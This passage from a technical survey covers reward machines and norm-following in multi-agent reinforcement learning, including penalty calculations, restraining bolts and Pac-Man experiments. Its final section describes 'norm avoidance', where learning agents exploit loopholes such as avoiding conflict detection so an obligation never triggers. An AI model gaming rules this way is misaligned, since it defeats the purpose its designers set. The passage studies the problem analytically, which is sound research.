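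The method also assumes that the abstract model is a "safe abstraction", meaning that for every step in the model, some joint policy can carry out that step in the real environment from any matching situation. The policy must eventually reach the next abstract state but need not keep the invariant on the way, so "safe" here means faithful rather than harmless. Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that a useful abstraction of this kind may not exist. The task must also be "learnable", meaning that the team has a uniform strategy for it in the model, and every agent must be able to observe when anyone breaks the invariant. Real detectors make mistakes, and in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that naive ways of using reward machines with noisy detections have pitfalls, but that the structure of the task can still help.

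A reward machine responds only after an action has broken the invariant, whereas a mask would block the action. If the goal is to keep the invariant forever, breaking it brings a reward of −1 and leaves the machine in the error state permanently. If the agents have to keep it only until they reach a goal, the reward for breaking it is 0 in the journal version, because Theorem 2 requires the total reward to be a probability. (The lecture slides give −1 here too.) The agents still lose their chance of earning 1, so without discounting the best policy is the one most likely to reach the goal with the invariant intact. With discounting, the best policy can be a riskier one that reaches the goal sooner. At γ = 0.9, a ten-step delay reduces a reward to about 35% of its value, so a shortcut that saves ten steps is better than a safe route even if it has a 60% risk of breaking the invariant.

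### How the computed machines perform

Varricchione and colleagues tested their machines in four environments:

| Task | Compared with | Result for the computed machines |
|---|---|---|
| CooperativeButtons, 3 agents | Handwritten machines of Neary and colleagues | Similar learning speed |
| Rendezvous, 10 agents | Handwritten machines of Neary and colleagues | Similar learning speed |
| Rendezvous, 25 agents | Nothing | Agents learned the task |
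| OfficeWorld, 1 agent, Q-learning | Handwritten machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues | Faster |
| OfficeWorld, 1 agent, learning from hypothetical cases | Handwritten machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues | Slower |
| WaterWorld, 2 agents | Joint training without a reward machine | Agents learned both tasks; the comparison pair never completed either |

The experiments used 10 runs of 250,000 training steps for CooperativeButtons and 10 runs of 150,000 steps for Rendezvous, in which agents meet and then separate. The 2023 version reported that agents learned faster with the computed machines, but the journal version calls the results comparable. Training took about as many steps with 25 agents as with 10, because each agent learns alone. The bottleneck was the model checker, which needed 23 hours to find the strategy.

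In OfficeWorld, which tests an invariant, a single agent on a 12 by 9 grid has to collect coffee and mail and bring them to the office without breaking the decorations. The computed machine requires the mail first and then the coffee, while the handwritten one allows either order. With plain Q-learning, the agent reached its best reward sooner with the computed machine. With the algorithm that also learns from hypothetical cases, it did so sooner with the handwritten machine, probably because that machine supplies four such experiences per step and the computed one three. The experiment measured average reward per step, which does not show how many decorations the agents broke while learning.

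In WaterWorld, two pursuers chase three evaders, all of them circles moving in a continuous space. In the simpler task, pursuer 1 has to catch evader 1, then pursuer 2 has to catch evader 2, and finally both have to catch evader 3 at the same time. In the harder task, each pursuer has to make two catches before the joint one. The pursuers with reward machines each trained alone for 10 million steps. A comparison pair received the same rewards without a reward machine and trained together for 20 million steps, counting each agent's action as a step. Because the two groups differed both in having a machine and in training separately, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It does show that the method works with continuous states and actions, to which the closest competing method, by C. Zhu and colleagues, does not easily extend.

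### Allowing every plan

The machine for OfficeWorld requires mail before coffee because it comes from a single strategy. If the coffee is nearer, the agent has to walk past it and come back. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction for single agents. The designer supplies a planning domain, which lists abstract actions and the facts that each requires and changes. In the paper's example, CraftWorld, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or from wood and grass at a toolshed.

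Unlike a sequential plan, which fixes the whole order of actions, a partial-order plan specifies only which actions must come before others, so the agent can get wood and iron in either order before using the factory. An algorithm lists all partial-order plans for the goal and builds one machine that tracks progress along any of them. For the bridge, this machine has nine states, compared with four for a single sequence. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is the quickest one that the machine accepts.

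Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy with this machine gets at least as much reward as the best policy with a machine built from any single plan. They also rank partial-order plans above sequential ones, but their proof covers only sequences that the partial-order plan allows. A sequential plan for the rope bridge is still better than a partial-order plan for the iron bridge when grass is close and iron is far away. Their second theorem is that the full machine leads to the quickest policy possible in the environment, as long as that policy follows one of the plans. The agent may therefore miss a quicker bridge if the designer leaves grass out of the planning domain.

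The experiments covered three CraftWorld tasks, with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells for each task and 10 million training steps per agent. In every task, agents with the full machine earned the highest median reward but took the longest to reach it. The medians for single-plan machines combine results from good and bad plans, so the gain is over a typical plan, not the best one. On one map, where the agent had to find either gold or a gem, the full machine led it to the gem in 60 steps, and a machine built only from the gem plan did equally well. Of the two plans for gold, the agent took 63 steps with the rope-bridge plan and could not complete the task with the iron-bridge plan, even after training. With the full machine, the designer does not have to guess which plan is best.

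In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of abstract actions. A team would also have to agree on which plan to follow, for instance by communicating, and Varricchione and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Rewarding an agent for retracing its steps

All these machines have a fixed number of states, so none can remember a path of arbitrary length. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) give the machine a stack, a memory in which it can add and remove symbols only at the top. Alechina is again a co-author, as are Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith, who helped invent reward machines.

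In their main example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return the way it came. During the search, the machine puts every move on the stack. At each step back, the agent has to reverse the move at the top of the stack, which the machine then removes. If the agent went right, right and down, it returns by going up, left and left. A search-and-rescue robot could use this to leave by a route it knows to be safe.

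The agent's policy can use the whole stack or only the top k symbols. With four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks of up to 20 symbols, and a table for a policy that uses the whole stack may need entries for each of them in every cell. If the policy uses only the top symbol, there are five cases, including the empty stack. In the maze, the top symbol is enough to choose the next move back.

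Varricchione and colleagues give a sufficient test for when the best policy that sees only the top k stack symbols is as good as the best policy that sees the full stack. The test checks whether all situations with the same position, machine state and top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions under the full view. This is stricter than necessary because, with discounting, an agent with a longer way back has a lower value even if its next move is the same. The test can also require calculations over infinitely many stacks, unless the designer limits their length.

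In the maze with a single treasure, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task at 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20, while the agent that saw the full stack learned it only at 5 by 5. The full-stack agent could in principle do at least as well with enough training, so the two differ in how fast they learn. Another extension of reward machines, by Bester and colleagues, uses counters instead of a stack. It also succeeded only in the 5 by 5 maze, and only with plain Q-learning. Storing a path as a number took so many counter operations that episodes probably ran out of time.

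An agent that sees only part of the stack can also miss information it needs. In the PaintWorld task, the stack holds one symbol for each of up to five paint stains, and the agent has to request the right amount of soap. Agents that could see more symbols earned higher rewards, and only the agent that saw all five learned the best policy. Designers still have to write pushdown machines by hand, but Varricchione and colleagues suggest generating them from formal grammars, which can describe nested patterns such as a path and its reversal.

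## Teaching agents to follow norms

The agents in the previous section share a goal, but cars at a junction each have their own destination and avoid collisions by following a rule about who goes first. In the last part of their 2025 tutorial, Alechina and Logan propose a way to teach learning agents such rules. Other researchers have studied how norms emerge among interacting agents, but Alechina and Logan start from a norm that people already use, such as right of way or taking turns, and turn it into a reward machine separate from the agent's task. The machine doesn't depend on a car's destination, so each car can learn the norm on its own.

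### From an obligation to a machine

Alechina and Logan write a norm as a conditional obligation with a deadline, a triple (cond, φ, d). The obligation comes into force when the condition cond is true. The agent satisfies it by bringing about the outcome φ before the deadline d, and otherwise violates it. For a car that has to give way, cond could be "another car is approaching from the right", φ "that car has passed" and d "the agent enters the junction". The tutorial says that such norms fit into a fragment of LTL. One way to write them is

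G(cond → (¬d U φ))

or "whenever a car approaches from the right, the agent stays out of the junction until that car has passed". Standard synthesis techniques turn the formula into a reward machine. With a penalty P for violations, it looks like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | cond, but neither φ nor d | In force | 0 |
| Waiting | cond and d, but not φ | Violated | −P |
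| Waiting | anything else | Waiting | 0 |
| In force | φ | Waiting | 0 |
| In force | d, but not φ | Violated | −P |
| In force | neither φ nor d | In force | 0 |

The designer still has two choices to make. One is how to treat an episode that ends while the other car is still at the junction. The formula is then false, because "until" requires φ to happen eventually. But under the definition in the 2018 survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, the agent has not violated the norm, because the deadline never arrived.

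The other choice is which state the machine enters after a violation. In the survey, a violated norm lapses and can come into force again, so the machine would return to "waiting". A machine that only tracks whether the LTL formula can still be true stays in "violated" permanently, because an "always" formula cannot become true once it has been broken. If that machine applies the penalty P only on entering "violated", all later violations go unpenalised.

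### Two trains on one track

The tutorial's example is Flatland, a simulated railway on a grid. Trains can move forward, turn left or turn right, and each tries to reach its destination as soon as possible. Two trains that enter the same stretch of track from opposite ends are in conflict. The norm is that one of them should avoid an upcoming conflict by turning onto another track that still leads to its goal.

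The machine has four states and reads three events: D, when the train detects a future conflict; ∗, when it gets stuck in one; and T, when it reaches its target. D triggers the obligation, and ∗ means the train has missed the deadline. No event marks the train turning off, so the machine cannot recognise the required outcome. T belongs to the train's task, so this machine is less independent of the task than the proposal suggests.

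The norm also doesn't specify which train should turn. If both trains detect the conflict and have learned to turn, both take a detour, but if each has learned that the other usually turns, they meet head on. A right-of-way rule avoids both outcomes by treating the two trains differently. Alechina and Logan report no experiments on the Flatland norm or any other, so the measured results in this area come from other groups' methods.

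### Computing norms without learning

Alechina had already modelled norms as automata, in a setting without learning. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), she, De Giacomo, Logan and Perelli define a dynamic norm as an automaton that reads the state of the world and outputs the actions that are currently illegal for each agent. Because the automaton has memory, it can forbid, for example, running an experiment before ethical approval. Agents cannot take illegal actions, so a dynamic norm works like a mask. Alechina and her colleagues note that the approach could be adapted to sanctions.

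The designer supplies a complete model of how the agents' actions change the world, and an objective in ATL*, a more expressive version of ATL. An algorithm then looks for a norm that achieves the objective. One objective in the paper is that a group D of juvenile delinquents should be unable to organise a road race:

¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩ F road race

Banning fast driving for everyone would achieve this, but it would conflict with a second objective, that ambulances can drive fast. A norm that restricts only the members of D satisfies both objectives.

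In a smaller example, agent 2 can either wait or ask agent 1 to work, and the objective is that agent 1 can rest for two moments after each piece of work. A norm with a counter can guarantee this by making "ask" illegal for two steps after each request.

The algorithm finds such norms by treating the norm as a strategy in an enlarged game. This typically takes double or triple exponential time, depending on how the objective combines claims about what groups of agents can and cannot do. Unlike a reward machine, this method does not depend on the agents' goals, because agents cannot take an unavailable action, however much they would gain from it.

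### How large the penalty must be

An optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the machine's LTLf formula when the machine supplies the whole reward. A norm machine adds its reward to a task reward, so the policy that maximises the sum may break the norm.

Suppose a car receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination, and the discount factor is 0.9. It arrives at step 5 if it enters the junction at step 3 without giving way, and at step 8 if it waits. The discounted return is 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90 for violating the norm and 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.30 for complying. A penalty P at step 3 lowers the return for violating by 0.9³ × P ≈ 0.73P, so P must exceed about 2.20 to outweigh the difference of about 1.60. With a penalty of 2, an agent that has learned the optimal policy violates the norm every time.

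The threshold depends on the task. If waiting delayed the car until step 20, the penalty would have to exceed 6.43. If the destination were worth 1,000, all these thresholds would be a hundred times higher. The designer therefore needs to know the task to set the machine's penalty, though not to write its states.

An infinite penalty would exceed every threshold. But if every route carries some risk of a violation, every policy has an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a careful one.

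A mask has no such threshold. It can block "enter the junction" while the obligation is in force, and whether it is in force depends only on the past. This is easy here because the deadline is the agent's own action. If the deadline were sunset, the mask would have to account for how long the required task takes and block detours early enough to leave time for it.

A mask is also no use for specifying what the agent should do after a violation that the mask makes impossible. Suppose the party robot has a second rule, "if you have given somebody two drinks, tell the host". If the mask works, this rule never applies. If a camera error lets a second drink through, the mask's record still shows only one, so the rule still does not apply. With reward machines, the designer can penalize the second drink and, separately, the failure to tell the host.

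### Can LTL express a norm?

Contrary-to-duty obligations are rules that take effect when an agent breaks another rule. They are central to a dispute over whether temporal logic is suited to representing norms. In 2015, the computer scientist Guido Governatori argued that it is not, using an example about privacy. The rules in his example forbid collecting personal data without a court's authorisation, but destroying the data unread makes up for the violation. They also forbid collecting medical data unless collecting personal data is permitted. Governatori translated these rules into LTL and found a sequence of events that satisfied every formula even though somebody had collected medical data illegally.

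Alechina, Dastani and Logan replied in 2018 that the problem lay in the translation, which rendered "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They wrote three LTL formulas that sort every possible sequence of events into exactly one class: fully compliant, weakly compliant (every illegal collection of personal data is later remedied) or violating. They added that a weakly compliant sequence would deserve a small sanction.

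In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni proved that no LTL operator can mean "it is obligatory that". The negation of an obligation is a permission, which nobody can violate, so every sequence complies with it. If an operator were true of exactly the sequences that comply, a sequence that complied with an obligation would make both a formula and its negation true. They also found that LTL can describe the sequences that comply with a norm, as Alechina and her co-authors had done. Alechina and Logan's proposal requires only such descriptions, so the impossibility proof does not affect it.

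Covering a whole set of norms with one formula is also difficult, because LTL has no way to let one rule override another. The designer has to write every exception into the condition of the rule it limits. Neufeld and colleagues automated this with an algorithm that starts from a logic made for norms, but the algorithm has to check every combination of basic facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact.

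Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder to express as a formula. The standard example is "do not kill" together with "if you kill, kill gently". A formula for full compliance rules out all killing, which makes the second rule redundant, while a formula for weak compliance allows any gentle killing, so the first rule has no effect.

They illustrated this with a game in which a merchant crosses a forest to a market, collecting wood and ore. Bandits attack in certain areas, and the merchant can fight, try to flee or hand over the goods. The norms are to stay out of dangerous areas and, if that fails, to hand over the goods. Under the full-compliance formula, the merchant can never leave the area around its home, because the only way out is dangerous. Under the weak formula, its most profitable path goes through two dangerous areas, although it could avoid the second.

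This objection applies to a single formula that treats every sequence as either acceptable or not. It affects masks, shields, and a reward machine built from all the norms at once, but not Alechina and Logan's machines if each norm has its own machine and penalty. Such penalties are close to the small sanction that Alechina and her co-authors suggested in 2018. The tutorial does not discuss contrary-to-duty obligations or how to set penalties when two norms conflict.

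### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan developed separate penalties into a full method in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). They first showed a problem with using De Giacomo's restraining bolt to reward compliance with a conditional norm. An agent complies with "do not cut down trees" whenever there is no tree, so the bolt rewards it for every step it spends in the game.

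In a small version of the merchant game, they compared three policies: obey the norm and reach the market, cut the tree and reach the market, or stay in a dangerous area collecting the bolt's reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying beats cutting only if the reward is above 103.1, and beats staying only if the reward is below 60.0, so no reward makes obeying the best policy. The same problem would arise with a norm machine that rewarded each compliant step, but not with one that only penalises violations.

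A normative restraining bolt therefore consists of formulas that describe violations, each with a penalty. For an obligation with a deadline, the formula is

F(cond ∧ (¬φ U d))

which says that at some point the condition held and the deadline then arrived before the outcome. This is Alechina and Logan's kind of norm, except that here φ comes too late if it arrives at the same moment as d. After a violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. A permission works as an exception, through a reward that cancels the penalty.

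With a penalty of 5 for entering danger and 120 for not handing over the goods, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which the game forced it to cross, and avoided the second. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, since it would have received the danger penalty whether or not it entered. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error.

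Their next paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), shows how to compute the penalties. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent has several separate rewards. Each norm is one objective, and the designer ranks the norms by importance. An algorithm finds the policies that are optimal for some choice of penalties, picks the one that respects the ranking, and calculates the smallest penalties that make it optimal. This is the same calculation that gave 2.20 for the car, but for a whole environment.

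Neufeld and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with these penalties first minimises violations of the most important norm, then violations of the next one as far as the first allows, and so on, with the agent's own task last. The proof concerns the discounted number of violations, so later ones count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now together count for 0.70, less than one violation now.

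In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of danger. The penalties were 15.5 for arriving after sunset and 57.5 for entering danger, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went round the other. When it had only the norm against danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. Computing the two penalties for a small grid took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

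That approach is not feasible for larger environments. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined normative restraining bolts with two standard deep-learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, in the video game Pac-Man. They also gave up the strict ranking of norms. Under a strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first, for example, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They searched for penalties that score well on a weighted mix of norm compliance and game points, in which a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one. They tried 100 settings for each set of norms and trained five agents per setting.

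The "vegan" norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. The "hungry" norm conflicts with the "vegan" norm and takes priority over it, requiring him to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. In the last row of the table, a contrary-to-duty norm also requires him to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which "hungry" was violated | Games won |
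|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Vegan and hungry | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Vegan and hungry | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| Vegan, hungry and standing still | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

Each result is an average over 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games. Agents trained with PPO handled the conflict between norms almost ideally, eating about one ghost per game and nearly always standing still afterwards. Agents trained with DQN did much worse on it. Agents that learned from screen images followed simple norms but failed when norms conflicted, apparently because the penalty for missing a deadline comes long after the mistake.

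Under the vegan norm alone, PPO averaged 0.005 violations per game, or about one in 200 games, while two earlier methods that plan with an abstract model of the game averaged 0.06 and 0.19. However, there is no proof in this version that PPO's rate will stay low.

Neufeld and colleagues suggest that techniques from reward machine research could help with delayed penalties, but expect they would need significant changes to work with norms. Alechina and Logan's proposal would probably face the same difficulty, since its penalties also arrive only at the deadline.

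### Avoiding the norm altogether

A learning agent can also escape a penalty by using loopholes to defeat a norm's purpose while keeping to its letter. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. They compare several remedies on benchmark examples and find that each has limitations.

A conditional obligation with a deadline has two such loopholes, since the agent can prevent the condition from becoming true or the deadline from arriving. A Pac-Man that never scores 100 points never violates the "hungry" norm, and its only incentive to keep scoring is the points it would otherwise forgo. In Flatland, the obligation begins when a train detects a conflict, so a train that can influence its own detection could learn to avoid detecting conflicts. Larger penalties increase the incentive to use both loopholes, and a mask with the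 same condition would have the same problem.

But sometimes the designer wants the agent to avoid the condition. A train that plans a route with no oncoming traffic never triggers the obligation either, and it serves the norm's purpose better than one that turns aside at the last moment. The triple (cond, φ, d) does not include that purpose, so it does not distinguish this train from the one that doesn't look.
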